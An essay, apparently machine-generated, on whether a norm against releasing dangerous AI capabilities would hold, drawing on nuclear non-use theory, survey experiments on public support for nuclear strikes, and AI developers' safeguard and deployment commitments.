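# How fragile would a norm against deploying dangerous AI capabilities be?

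## What is a norm of restraint, and how can we tell whether one is fragile?

Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models sometimes hold back a finished model because it could help people do serious harm. Usually no law requires this. For example, a developer might have a new model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software and write the code to exploit them. Both security teams and criminals would want it, and a rival is a few months behind. Releasing the model now would make the capability available months earlier than it otherwise would be. But waiting would lose the developer revenue and perhaps its lead, and the rival may release something comparable soon anyway. The developer's choice will depend on the money, on what it expects the rival to do, and on whether people in the industry consider such a release irresponsible.

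A norm of restraint is a shared understanding among actors that they will not use or release a technology even though they could. Scholars have developed the relevant ideas most fully for nuclear weapons, which no state has used in war since August 1945. The nuclear literature is a better source of concepts and tests than of forecasts, because the comparison with AI has limits. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of articles that make the comparison, notes that arms control verification methods work poorly for software with both civilian and military uses. It also relays warnings against overstating the lessons of nuclear history. Another difference is that AI companies make their money by releasing models, while states have no comparable commercial reason to use nuclear weapons.

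### Norm, taboo and tradition

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald, in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), defines a norm as a shared expectation about behaviour, a standard of right and wrong. A taboo is an especially forceful norm against something people regard as dangerous, held so deeply that they hardly consider breaking it, whatever the benefit. Tannenwald insists that the taboo is the belief about the behaviour, not the behaviour itself. Eight decades without nuclear use therefore don't by themselves show that a taboo exists, because a state that has never found the bomb worth using would have the same record as one that finds it abhorrent.

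To show that the belief exists, Tannenwald's earlier article *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (2005) looked at how leaders and publics talk, at treaties and institutions, and at changes in military policy. The nuclear case does not fit this pattern perfectly. When Tannenwald wrote, no treaty expressly outlawed the use of nuclear weapons. One now does, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Five states may, for now, lawfully possess the weapons and prepare to use them. So even the standard example of a modern taboo allows some states to build, improve and rehearse with the weapons, as long as they don't use them.

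A rival school describes nuclear restraint as a tradition of non-use, which rests on precedent, reputation and self-interest. Its main proponent is T. V. Paul, author of *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons*. Reviewers of the book describe decision makers who worry less about violating a moral taboo than about antagonising other states. *Hiroshima, Nagasaki and seventy years of nuclear non-use*, in The Strategist, summarises Paul's argument that nuclear states deter themselves because the horrendous consequences of nuclear use would badly damage the user's reputation.

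Battistelli and Farruggia (2025), in *Public Opinion Between Rearmament and Crisis of the Nuclear Taboo*, doubt that a tradition and a taboo are incompatible notions, and think the public's lasting aversion matters more than what it is called. That may be right for measuring aversion, but the distinction is central to predicting when restraint will end. Leaders who follow a tradition will reconsider restraint whenever precedent, reputation or interest favors abandoning it, while leaders who hold a taboo do not treat the question as open.

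People can decide whether to do something by comparing its likely consequences with those of the alternatives, or by asking what someone in their position ought to do, in which case they may never make a comparison. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) concluded from a survey experiment that Americans judge nuclear use largely by its military utility, which is reasoning about consequences. In practice the two ways of deciding overlap, because even a cynical leader with no moral objection has to count other people's moral objections among the drawbacks of acting.

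### Five mechanisms, five breaking points

In *Five Questions on the Logic of Nuclear Nonuse* (2025), Colleen Larkin and Stacie Goddard complain that the debate had hardened into two sides, one explaining nonuse by morality and the other by self-preservation. They argue that each explanation contains several mechanisms, which do not all fail under the same conditions. Their test case is the precise, low-yield nuclear weapon, which could destroy a command centre and leave the city around it standing. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press estimated that a US strike on China's missile silos would kill three to four million people with existing Minuteman III missiles, but might kill as few as 700 with precise weapons.

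Self-interest could explain nuclear restraint in two ways, with opposite implications for precise weapons. If leaders hold back because retaliation would do too much damage, then anything that makes a nuclear exchange less destructive weakens restraint, and precise weapons make nuclear use more likely. If restraint depends instead on leaders believing that the opponent would retaliate, it fails when they doubt the opponent's resolve. An attacker who strikes one airfield may gamble that nobody will destroy a city in response. A threat to answer in kind with a small, accurate weapon is easier to believe, so in this case precise weapons make nuclear use less likely.

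The moral mechanisms also differ in what would make them fail. Someone who holds the taboo rejects any nuclear weapon, however small or accurate. That restraint would fail if people stopped seeing nuclear weapons as a separate category. But an objection based on the slaughter of civilians is weaker against a weapon that spares them, so a technical improvement can end that restraint even if people's moral views stay the same.

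Goddard and Larkin propose a fifth mechanism, contestation, which is argument over what a norm requires and which of several norms applies. Because norms can conflict, an official who wants to use a small nuclear weapon can appeal to a duty to reduce harm against the taboo, saying that the weapon would kill fewer people than a long conventional campaign. Larkin adds that such arguments are often fiercest when a technology is new and uncertainty is high. On this view, a norm gives way when its defenders lose the argument, not at a fixed threshold. Defenders can contribute to that loss by how they word their case, since campaigners who condemn the bomb as indiscriminate make a discriminate one easier to defend. The mechanism is realistic but is little help in forecasting, because almost any outcome is consistent with somebody having won an argument. When asked how precision weapons will affect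 the norm of non-use, Goddard replied that nobody knows.

These mechanisms can apply beyond nuclear weapons. An AI developer would face penalties from courts, governments and customers instead of military retaliation, so it would probably abandon restraint under rather different conditions.

| What holds the developer back | Restraint would give way when |
|---|---|
| Cost of the response | lawsuits, regulation and lost trust look small beside the revenue from a release |
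| Credibility of the response | the developer stops believing that governments or customers would act on their warnings |
| Taboo | managers start to discuss release as one option among others |
| Protection of bystanders | safeguards appear to keep outsiders from harm |
| Contestation | the developer persuades others that withholding the model does more damage than releasing it |

### Four questions to ask of any norm

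Motives are hard to observe, so it is easier to look at how a norm holds up under strain. Four questions cover most of what matters: whether support for the norm falls as the benefit of breaking it rises, whether it survives a violation, whether it holds where nobody can retaliate, and whether people agree on exactly what it forbids.

If support for a norm falls as the benefit of breaking it rises, people are weighing the norm against that benefit. We would expect this decline for a tradition but not for a pure taboo. Very few norms would hold regardless of the benefit, however, so a decline alone tells us little. It matters more how steep the decline is and whether it begins at benefits that actors are likely to encounter. A norm is shallow if people drop it for a modest gain.

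A robust norm survives a violation, unlike conditional restraint, in which each actor holds back only as long as the others do. The nuclear record can't show which of these the norm against nuclear use is, because nobody has broken it since 1945, so the evidence has to come from norms that someone did break. Tannenwald observes that societies with taboos usually also have ways of containing the danger after a transgression, so that it does not spread by "contagion". How other actors respond therefore matters as much as the violation itself. The norm may become stronger if they condemn and punish the violator, but it collapses if they copy the violator.

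The nuclear record offers much more evidence about retaliation. For about the first ten years of the nuclear age, the United States had either a monopoly or an overwhelming advantage. It later fought enemies without nuclear weapons in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan, and did not use its own. Tannenwald points out that in the 1991 Gulf War, a small nuclear weapon used on Iraqi troops in the desert would have been militarily useful and would have killed few civilians. Britain did not use nuclear weapons in the Falklands, nor did the Soviet Union use them to avoid defeat in Afghanistan. Tannenwald infers that fear of retaliation cannot fully explain this restraint, and that a normative element is a necessary but not sufficient part of the explanation. The inference is sound, but it does not rule out Paul's tradition, because a state that is safe from nuclear retaliation may still fear damaging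 its reputation or setting a precedent. The question of retaliation is perhaps the most revealing of the four for AI, because a company cannot retaliate against a rival's release in the military sense. It can mostly just release a model of its own, which may mildly punish the rival but does not punish the public.

Clarity matters because actors can only keep to a line, and punish others for crossing it, if they see it in the same place. Tannenwald calls the nuclear taboo a "bright line" norm, meaning that there is no middle ground between no use and one use. The economist Thomas Schelling called such a line a focal point, a solution people converge on because it stands out. "No nuclear weapons" stands out in a way that a limit of so many kilotons does not. This line was not yet established in 1956, when Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, expected the world to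 accept nuclear weapons as soon as countries could get them. According to Tannenwald, two moral views competed in those years. The military traditionally held that a weapon is neutral and everything depends on how it is used, while the opposing view held that the weapon itself is unacceptable. The second view prevailed after a struggle, and its supporters then had to defend the prohibition each time engineers produced a smaller nuclear weapon.

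### What an AI norm would forbid

A nuclear norm forbids detonations, which the whole world notices. The corresponding act in AI is deployment, or making a model available for use, and it comes in degrees. A developer can offer a model to everyone, to selected outsiders, or only to its own staff.

Internal deployment is the use of a model by the developer's own staff. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe how it differs from public release. Companies often run "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and they can let a model change experimental code or start training other models. Customers, journalists and independent researchers regularly produce information about a public model, but outsiders learn only what the company chooses to tell them about an internal one. A developer could thus get credit for restraint by withholding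 a dangerous model from the public while using it to build its successor. Whether that violates the norm depends on what "deploy" means. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that in most of the texts it examined, the word could cover more than public or commercial release, and that some definitions expressly included internal use.

Developers limit misuse of a deployed model with safeguards such as training it to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and checking who gets access. These safeguards depend on the developer keeping control of the model. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control by publishing the weights, the numerical parameters that make the model work, so that anyone can download and run it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) stress in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that no one can recall published weights and that users can remove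 the safeguards far more easily than from a closed model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) counts thousands of open-weight text models that users have retrained specifically to disable safeguards. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues put the lead of the best closed models over the best open-weight ones at less than a year. A developer that withholds a capability can therefore delay its spread for only a limited time, unless the makers of open-weight models withhold it too.

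"Restraint" in AI can refer to two separate norms. A capability norm forbids ever releasing a particular capability, while a safeguards norm forbids releasing it without adequate safeguards. The safeguards norm is the one companies have put in writing. In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they undertook not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below set thresholds. The UK government announced that 16 companies had signed, and that they would define the thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate.

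A single release can break the capability norm while respecting the safeguards norm. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic declined to make its model Claude Mythos Preview generally available, but its statement, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, said it eventually aimed to let users deploy models of that class safely. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that less than three months later the company released a model of that class to the public, with safeguards meant to stop people from using it to hack infrastructure or ask about sensitive biology. Anyone who had taken the April decision for a capability norm would have seen that norm collapse, though the company did roughly what its statement had announced.

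The difference between the two AI norms resembles the dispute Tannenwald describes, over whether to condemn a weapon itself or judge how people use it. Safeguards in AI are also much like precision in the nuclear debate, since both are meant to remove the harm and keep the capability. Breaches of the capability norm are easier to see because a general release is public, though people can still dispute whether a given model has the capability in question. But following that norm means giving up sales, and it loses much of its point once a rival has released the same thing. The safeguards norm permits the sale, so it may well last longer under competition. Its weakness is that someone has to judge whether the safeguards are "adequate". In June 2026 the developer made that judgement itself, declaring its safeguards "robust enough for a general release" in a press release quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic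 Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards*. A company under pressure could require a little less of its filters with each model while still claiming to follow the norm, and outsiders would find it hard to tell when the breach occurred.

For open-weight models, the two norms are almost the same. If users can remove the safeguards, a developer can hardly make a dangerous model safe to publish except by keeping the dangerous knowledge out of it from the start. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) concludes that developers must not release what they cannot release safely. Mistakes are also harder to fix after release, because a developer that has published the weights depends on users to install any update, whereas a company that runs a closed model on its own computers can tighten a weak filter by the next day.

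## Do people reject nuclear weapons on principle, or only when restraint is cheap?

American support for President Harry Truman's decision to drop atomic bombs on Japan fell from 85 percent right after the war to 45 percent in 2015, according to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*. The drop may not show that a norm has taken hold, because people give up nothing by disapproving of a bombing seventy years later. As Stanford News reports in *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons*, the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino pointed out that no such poll had made people face Truman's choice between killing Japanese civilians and sending American soldiers into an invasion.

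Survey experiments can test whether people still support the norm against using nuclear weapons when breaking it would bring a larger benefit. Researchers write several versions of a mock news story that differ in one fact, such as how many soldiers a nuclear strike would save, and randomly assign each participant to read one. Because the groups are otherwise alike, any difference in their answers that is larger than chance would explain can be attributed to that fact. Researchers can survey thousands of ordinary people this way, but not the few who could order a strike.

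### What a taboo would predict

A respondent's threshold is the smallest military benefit for which they would choose the nuclear weapon. People who weigh the norm against other things have a threshold, though it may be very high. People who hold a taboo in Tannenwald's sense have none, because no benefit would be enough. People who regard the bomb as just another weapon would choose it for any advantage.

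If everyone held the taboo, support for a nuclear strike would stay close to zero whatever its benefits. If half the population held it and the other half had no scruples, support would be about 50 percent whether the strike saved a thousand soldiers or forty thousand. Support can rise between those two scenarios only if some people would accept a strike to save forty thousand soldiers but not to save a thousand.

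Let S(b) be the share of respondents who choose the nuclear strike when its benefit is b. Then S(b₂) − S(b₁) is the share who refuse at a small benefit b₁ but choose the strike at a larger benefit b₂. The share who could hold a taboo is at most 1 − S(b₂). It may be much smaller, because some of those who still refuse at b₂ would have agreed if the benefit were larger.

Rising support for nuclear use is therefore evidence against a taboo, though not against a tradition of non-use. It shows that people are weighing the norm against other considerations, and it leaves fewer people who could hold a taboo. Low support is weak evidence of a taboo unless the nuclear weapon offers a real advantage, because otherwise people have little reason to choose it.

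### When the nuclear weapon works better

In the foundational experiment, *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino asked Americans about a strike on an al-Qaeda atomic bomb laboratory in Syria, varying how effective nuclear and conventional weapons would be. Willingness to use the nuclear weapon rose sharply when it was more effective, which would not happen if people held a taboo against it. In another version, the United States had already carried out the nuclear strike, killing about 1,000 people, so respondents judged someone else's decision.

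The Americans who opposed nuclear use mostly gave a practical reason, which was that it could set a precedent and lead other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. This reasoning is close to Paul's tradition, and it makes restraint fragile because it depends on other states' restraint. If another state had already used a nuclear weapon, people who objected only because of the precedent would have little objection left, except perhaps that a second use makes a third more likely. An AI developer that withholds a model only to avoid starting a race is in a similar position, because that reason disappears once a rival has released one.

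To test whether Americans are unusual in their views on nuclear use, Dill, Sagan and Valentino ran a survey experiment in the United States, Britain, France and Israel (*Kettles of Hawks*, 2022). Israelis were the most willing to use nuclear weapons, the French and Americans were roughly level, and the British were consistently the least willing. In every country, a majority or near majority would support using nuclear weapons when they were more effective than the conventional options, and support fell as civilian deaths rose. British support was lower but varied with effectiveness and casualties in the same way, so low support alone doesn't show that a taboo exists.

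### Soldiers against civilians

A nuclear strike on a terrorist laboratory is fairly easy to support, because the civilians it kills are not the target. *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) tested a harder case. In July 2015, it presented a representative sample of Americans with a story modelled on Truman's decision to bomb Hiroshima. Iran has attacked a US warship in the Persian Gulf, and Congress has declared war. The president can send troops to march on Tehran, losing about 20,000 American lives, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to force a surrender. Some respondents read that the bomb would kill 100,000 civilians, and others read that it would kill 2 million.

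The Harvard Crimson (2017) reported that Sagan, speaking at Harvard, put support for a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians at 60 percent. When the expected toll rose to 2 million, the share of respondents who preferred the strike fell to less than half, but just over 59 percent would have backed a president who ordered it, about as many as for the smaller toll. Stanford News reports that even more people approved of a conventional attack that killed 100,000 civilians. The norm against killing civilians was thus at least as weak in this scenario as the norm against nuclear weapons, and the experiment tests both at once.

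In July 2021, Joshua Schwartz gave about 900 Americans nearly the same story, with 100,000 expected civilian deaths (*When Foreign Countries Push the Button*, 2024). Some read that the United States was considering a nuclear strike, and others read that Israel was. Of those who read about an American strike, 53.7 percent would have approved of it, but only 40.1 percent preferred it to continuing the ground war. Schwartz also offered an option missing from the 2015 survey, withdrawing all soldiers before Iran surrendered. Only about a third preferred the nuclear strike to withdrawal.

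The same people gave these answers about the same bomb, so the level of support depends heavily on the question. Withdrawal allows restraint with few American deaths, though the country has to give up its war aim, and about two thirds chose restraint when they had that option. Schwartz considers approval the most relevant measure for policy, because politicians probably care more about how the public reacts afterwards than about what it would have preferred beforehand. Approval is a reasonable measure for predicting whether voters would punish a president, but preference is a better measure of whether people hold a principle, because people can approve out of loyalty of a decision they would not have made.

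Sagan and Valentino had found no significant gap between preference and approval for the same toll of 100,000 civilian deaths. Schwartz suggests that the norm may have strengthened somewhat since then, though differences between the two samples could also explain the different results.

### How many soldiers the norm is worth

The most detailed test came after Russia had invaded Ukraine and made nuclear threats against the West. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports a survey of 2,957 American adults recruited through the online platform Prolific in September and October 2024. The researchers asked for equal numbers of men and women and of Republicans and Democrats, so the sample is not a cross-section of the country.

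The story was again the Iran war, which the United States was expected to win either way. The researchers varied the number of American soldiers who would die if the ground war continued, from 100 to 40,000, and the nuclear strike would reduce these deaths to zero. One version gave no number and spoke only of political tension and public opposition at home. Within each version, about half of the respondents considered a strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians and the rest one that would kill 2 million. The counts in the supplement to *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* give these results:

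| US soldiers who would die in the ground war | Prefer a nuclear strike that kills 100,000 | Prefer a nuclear strike that kills 2 million |
|---|---|---|
| No number given | 13.8% | 14.8% |
| 100 | 20.8% | 22.7% |
| 1,000 | 25.5% | 24.7% |
| 8,000 | 35.5% | 31.9% |
| 20,000 | 45.9% | 35.9% |
| 40,000 | 50.0% | 35.9% |

Each percentage comes from about 200 people and could be off by six or seven points, so small differences between neighbouring rows mean little. The overall rise is far too large to be chance. Support for the strike that kills 100,000 grew by 29 points as troop losses rose from 100 to 40,000, so the number of soldiers decided the matter for roughly three in ten respondents. At most half of respondents could have held a taboo against nuclear weapons. More people refused the larger strike (64 percent at the highest troop losses), but a taboo against the weapon can't explain the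 difference, because both strikes use the same kind of weapon.

Probably fewer than half of the respondents reject nuclear weapons on principle. They also said how strongly they held their preference, and we would expect people who find nuclear use unthinkable to reject it strongly. The share who strongly preferred the ground war to the strike on 100,000 civilians fell from 49 percent with 100 soldiers at stake to 18 percent with 40,000 at stake. Some of that 18 percent may have had practical reasons, such as fear of escalation, so the figure is better treated as an upper limit. Most of the others who still refused the bomb did so slightly or moderately, as people do when they find a decision close.

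Whether this makes the norm shallow depends on how many soldiers' lives a nuclear strike is likely to save. When 1,000 American soldiers would otherwise die, three quarters of respondents still reject a strike that would save them all. According to the study, the recent wars in Iraq and Afghanistan suggest American losses far below 20,000, and the norm has considerable support in a war of that kind. People don't abandon it for small benefits, but it is fair to call it shallow because half the public abandons it when losses reach those of a major war, when a government would also be under the most pressure to use nuclear weapons.

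The results at the low end may understate people's aversion to using nuclear weapons. In the version with 100 expected deaths, participants still read that American troops "continue to suffer heavy losses", and that Iran killed 2,403 sailors when it sank an aircraft carrier. Some may have doubted the figure of 100, or wanted revenge for the sailors. Without these details, fewer than one in five Americans might have been willing to kill 100,000 civilians to save 100 soldiers.

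### Weighing, but not careful weighing

*Atomic Aversion* described its respondents as driven largely by consequences. The 2024 results support this only in part, since people who weighed consequences carefully would distinguish between 100,000 and 2 million deaths. When up to 1,000 American soldiers were at stake, support was practically the same for a strike killing 100,000 Iranians as for one killing 2 million. Support differed clearly only when American losses were large enough to compare with the smaller Iranian toll. One respondent thought it acceptable to kill 100,000 foreigners to save 40,000 Americans, but not to kill 2 million.

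The researchers explain this with psychic numbing, the tendency of feelings to grow much more slowly than the number of victims. Prospect theory, a psychological model of how people judge gains and losses, makes a related prediction: saving 8,000 soldiers should seem more valuable if it reduces losses from 8,000 to zero than if it reduces them from 20,000 to 12,000. The survey confirmed this. People did weigh consequences, but they gave the most weight to their own side and judged numbers by comparison. That makes their restraint harder to predict, because it can change with how an adviser presents the figures.

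Support for using nuclear weapons can also change with the list of options. Later in the survey, all respondents had to choose between the ground war, a strike that would kill 100,000 people and a strike that would kill 2 million. Among those who had first considered only the larger strike, support for using a nuclear weapon rose from 27.6 to 40.0 percent. Almost one in five of the people who had refused the larger strike now chose the smaller one, and one of them wrote, "It's kind of like a bargain."

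The reverse effect, which the researchers had also expected, hardly appeared. Among respondents who had started with the smaller strike, support for nuclear use rose only from 31.6 to 32.2 percent once they saw that strike beside a worse one. The two groups ended up with identical options, yet differed by eight points because of what they had considered first. A taboo should not work like this, since a person who finds all nuclear use unthinkable has no reason to accept it more readily after seeing a deadlier version. Similarly, managers at an AI company who would never have agreed to a limited release of a dangerous model might accept it as the moderate alternative to a general release.

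### Principles in favour of the bomb

People vary widely around the average. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* also measured how punitive respondents were by counting their punitive views on eight subjects, including the death penalty, abortion, the southern border and whether some people deserve to suffer. Among roughly the most punitive third, 42 percent chose to kill 100,000 civilians to save 100 soldiers, and 65 percent did so to save 40,000 soldiers.

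A survey that stopped at 100 soldiers could easily have mistaken the least punitive respondents' reluctance for a taboo. With 100 soldiers at stake, only one of 69 chose the strike that would kill 100,000. With 40,000 at stake, 18 of 62 did, or 29 percent. Over the same range, their support for a strike that would kill 2 million rose only from 8 to 12 percent. These groups are small, but the pattern suggests that many of these respondents were protecting civilians rather than observing a ban on a weapon.

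Party mattered too, mainly because Republicans held more punitive views. Overall, 43.5 percent of Republicans and 20.6 percent of Democrats preferred the strike that kills 100,000, but among the most punitive members of each party the figures were almost equal, at about 47 percent. Women supported nuclear strikes more often than men whenever the story gave a number of American deaths, though their preference was more often slight. When the story left the number out, men supported the strikes more often. The researchers think women cared more about protecting the troops.

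Some people support using nuclear weapons on principle, and asking whether people reject them on principle or only when restraint is easy leaves this group out. In a June 2021 experiment about a terrorist laboratory, Schwartz found that 89 percent of respondents who judged a nuclear strike ethical approved of it, against 17 percent of those who judged it unethical. Schwartz concedes that people may decide first and find the moral reason afterwards. Either way, appeals to morality will not reliably produce restraint when many people think saving their own soldiers is the moral choice.

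### When another country strikes

A norm also depends on what people think when someone else breaks it. Schwartz tested this in four experiments in 2021, two of which are discussed above. The September experiment surveyed more than 650 people in India, and the other three each surveyed between 800 and just over 900 Americans. Three of the four experiments adapted the scenario from *Atomic Aversion*, in which a strike destroys a terrorist group's atomic weapons laboratory and unintentionally kills 1,000 civilians. Schwartz varied which country carried out the strike. The table shows the share who approved of nuclear use.

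| Respondents and target | By their own country | By an ally or partner | By another country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans, laboratory (June) | 53.8% | France 54.3% | Pakistan 44%, Russia 40% |
| Americans, Iranian city (July) | 53.7% | Israel 48.9% | – |
| Indians, laboratory (September) | 55.7% | United States 54.5% | Pakistan 37% |
| Americans, laboratory (December) | 62.9% | – | Russia 47% |

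Between 37 and 54 percent of respondents approved of strikes by foreign countries. The differences in approval between a respondent's own country and its allies or partners were small enough to be due to chance, but approval was clearly lower for countries that were neither. Schwartz had predicted in advance that people would judge allies more harshly than their own government, so it is less likely that the design favoured this result.

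The December experiment suggests that Americans who condemned a Russian nuclear strike were objecting mainly to Russia's use of force rather than to the weapon. The experiment also included conventional strikes on the same laboratory, and 72.8 percent of Americans approved when their own country carried one out, about ten points more than for a nuclear strike. For a Russian strike, the gap was only two or three points. The ten-point gap roughly measures how much the weapon itself counted against an American strike, and a gap that small is hard to reconcile with a taboo.

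None of the targets in these experiments could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Schwartz expects support for nuclear use to be lower when they could. He cites a study by Lauren Sukin in which majorities of Americans and South Koreans opposed using nuclear weapons first against Russia or North Korea, even after those countries had made nuclear threats. Fear of retaliation may explain much of this opposition. In *The Nuclear Taboo Is a Myth* (2024), Schwartz also accepts that a weaker norm exists, because many people rejected nuclear use even in stories that emphasized its benefits. According to UMass Amherst, Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery lowered support just by asking people about law and ethics first.

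The findings on allies matter most for the tradition of non-use, which rests partly on the expected damage to a country's reputation. In the 1950s, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles warned that using nuclear weapons over Berlin "would surely cost us our allies". If people in allied countries would approve of nuclear use about as readily as Americans do, it may damage alliances less than Dulles assumed, at least when the target has no nuclear weapons. Leaders who came to believe this would have one less reason to hold back. But as Schwartz points out, a mistaken belief can restrain a government as effectively as a correct one, as long as its leaders hold it.

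## Do these surveys show that the norm itself is weak?

In Sagan and Valentino's Iran survey, 56 percent of respondents preferred a nuclear strike on a city to a longer ground war. Their conclusion, which they repeat in *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, applies after a provocation, when American soldiers' lives are at stake. In that situation, they argue, most Americans do not treat the first use of nuclear weapons as a taboo, and "their commitment to noncombatant immunity is shallow". Noncombatant immunity is the rule that armies must not attack civilians.

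The survey results imply a fragile norm only if several more assumptions are true. Respondents must have wanted what they chose and known what it involved. They must also resemble the people who would give the order, and answer as they would in a real war. Critics have tested all of these assumptions and found more support for some than for others.

### Only two options

The Iran story let respondents choose only between the bomb and the ground war. Carpenter and Montgomery (2020), in *The Stopping Power of Norms*, reran the survey with different questions, one of them open-ended. According to UMass Amherst, most people who got the open-ended question rejected both options and proposed negotiation, withdrawal or air attacks on military targets. Many found the idea of attacking a city hard to believe and called it un-American. Carpenter and Montgomery conclude that a majority would probably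 oppose such an attack in real life.

They also asked about people's reasons. In the original survey, some supporters of the bombing said Iranians deserved it. *Americans are shockingly willing to kill civilians nope* (2019), a blog post by one of the two researchers, reports that only 12 percent of those who preferred to target civilians in the rerun gave this reason, and 6 percent when the question was open-ended. This is mildly reassuring, because a wish for revenge is harder to argue with than a belief that nothing else will save the troops.

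The best reply is that an open question lets people avoid the dilemma. Someone who answers "negotiate" has not said what they would do if Iran refused, and a norm is tested only when the better options have run out. But wars rarely leave a president with exactly two options. The original survey is therefore a fair test of what people accept when forced into such a choice, but a poor guide to how often they would face one.

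Answers to the added questions about law and ethics support both sides. More than 80 percent of respondents agreed, strongly or somewhat, that civilians should never be the object of attack, and these people were less likely to approve of the strike. But if 80 percent of a population hold that principle and 56 percent prefer the strike, at least 36 percent must do both. The two figures come from different surveys, so the overlap may be smaller. Even so, many people probably endorse the rule and set it aside when soldiers are dying, which is roughly what Sagan and Valentino meant by "shallow".

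Sagan and Valentino can accept that asking about law and ethics first lowers support, since they had called for research on ways to blunt the public's "disturbing instincts". Montgomery's summary was that "norms matter when they are invoked", which leaves open who would invoke them in a war.

The order of the questions can also weaken the norm. *Breaking Bad?* (Carpenter, Montgomery and Nylen, 2020) treats this as a reason to distrust the surveys. People who had first considered the Iran scenario were much more likely to call the bombing of civilians legal than those who answered the legal question first. Telling respondents about earlier survey results could also inflate support for war crimes. The published figures for such support may therefore be too high. But if one invented news story can change people's idea of what the law forbids, weeks of wartime news could presumably change it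 more.

Sukin ran a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of a strike independently and at random, rather than relying on a single story. Expected civilian casualties influenced Americans most, and effectiveness mattered too. But the type of weapon also made a difference when casualties and effectiveness were the same, as we would expect if people hold norms against particular kinds of weapons. In the Iran survey, 67 percent preferred the strike when the bombs were conventional, 11 points more than when they were nuclear, a gap close to the one Schwartz found.

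### What people know about the bomb

General Leslie Groves, who directed the American atomic bomb project, feared that public outrage over Hiroshima would make nuclear weapons unusable. In November 1945 he told a Senate committee that radiation exposure was a pleasant way to die. The political scientists Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells recount this in Political Violence at a Glance's *Do Americans Support Using Nuclear Weapons Because They Don't Understand the Consequences?* (2019) and think Groves was right to worry about how much Americans knew.

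Koch and Wells ran two survey experiments in which some respondents read vivid descriptions of what nuclear and conventional weapons do to a city. The War Prevention Initiative reports that these descriptions made people less likely to support a nuclear strike, as did an explicit risk of retaliation. Bowen, Goldfien and Graham (2023) also reduced support, according to Schwartz, by telling respondents about casualties and environmental damage.

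Schwartz replies that none of these studies found an absolute prohibition, only lower support for nuclear use. That is a good argument against the claim that a taboo exists, but it does not settle whether the norm is weak. If people turn against nuclear use once they understand it, the high approval in other surveys is partly due to respondents not understanding what they were approving.

In a real debate, supporters of a strike would argue their case too, so Sagan and Valentino (2025), in *Atomic Arguments and Counter-Arguments*, tested arguments for and against nuclear use in direct competition. *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, an account from CISAC, the Stanford security centre that Sagan co-directs, suggests that warnings about future strategic consequences may persuade more people than moral claims do. If so, campaigners against nuclear use would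 do best with strategic arguments, which support a tradition of non-use rather than a taboo.

Information may also come too late. Before a first strike, people would hear a lot about the enemy's attacks, but they would see pictures of the burned city only afterwards. Koch and Wells found that respondents were more likely to support a strike when the president made the decision than when they made it themselves, possibly because the public rallies behind a president in a crisis. The public might punish the president after learning the consequences, but that wouldn't undo the strike. A president who expected to be punished could still hold back, so a lot depends on how leaders think.

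### The people who would give the order

Logan (2025), in *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, ran parallel survey experiments and found that US military officers and strategists were significantly more reluctant to use nuclear weapons than the American public. Members of the public who knew a lot about nuclear weapons, or cared a lot about the issue, answered more like the officers and strategists. This fits Koch and Wells's finding that information makes people cautious, although people who already dislike nuclear weapons may be more likely to read about them. Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf (2024), in *Elite-public gaps in support for nuclear and chemical strikes*, also found substantial differences between British citizens and members of parliament, so the gap is not limited to Americans or the military.

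Surveys of officials are still surveys. During the Cold War, however, senior American officials and officers also played war games, in which they acted out invented crises and then explained their decisions. Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, went through the records of 26 games held between 1958 and 1972, against opponents with and without nuclear weapons. Players worried about retaliation and their reputation, or thought conventional weapons would work better. Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, sets out how often each reason came up:

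| Reason for not using nuclear weapons | Games in which players gave it | Games in which it was the only reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of retaliation | 12 | 5 |
| No military need | 9 | 1 |
| Reputation | 8 | 0 |
| Ethics | 3 | 0 |
| Precedent | 1 | 0 |

Ludvik sees notably little support for a taboo here, since officials who held one should have talked about right and wrong more often. It is hard to explain this by saying that the players found nuclear use unthinkable, because in many of these games they discussed nuclear weapons and gave other reasons for rejecting them. They also rarely mentioned precedent, which is surprising because it was the main worry of the Americans who opposed nuclear use in *Atomic Aversion*. Perhaps the record of non-use was still too short in the 1960s for officials to think it worth protecting.

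The counts are rough, as Ludvik considers about a quarter of Pauly's coding decisions debatable. He also points out that restraint in some of the games may need no explanation. For example, Pauly's appendix describes the first game only as a "Poland crisis", and NATO did not intervene when the Soviet Union actually invaded Hungary and Czechoslovakia. Another game was a much harder test of restraint because its designers had tried to make small nuclear weapons as attractive and free of risk as possible. Even so, the players never saw how nuclear bombing could effectively deter further attack.

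Undergraduates who played similar games at Stanford in the 1960s were much less cautious than the officials, so we should not use public surveys to estimate how leaders would decide. But the officials held back mostly because they feared retaliation and saw little military need for the bomb, so their restraint is better evidence about their situation than about their principles. The same people might have decided differently if they had faced a weaker enemy and had a more useful bomb.

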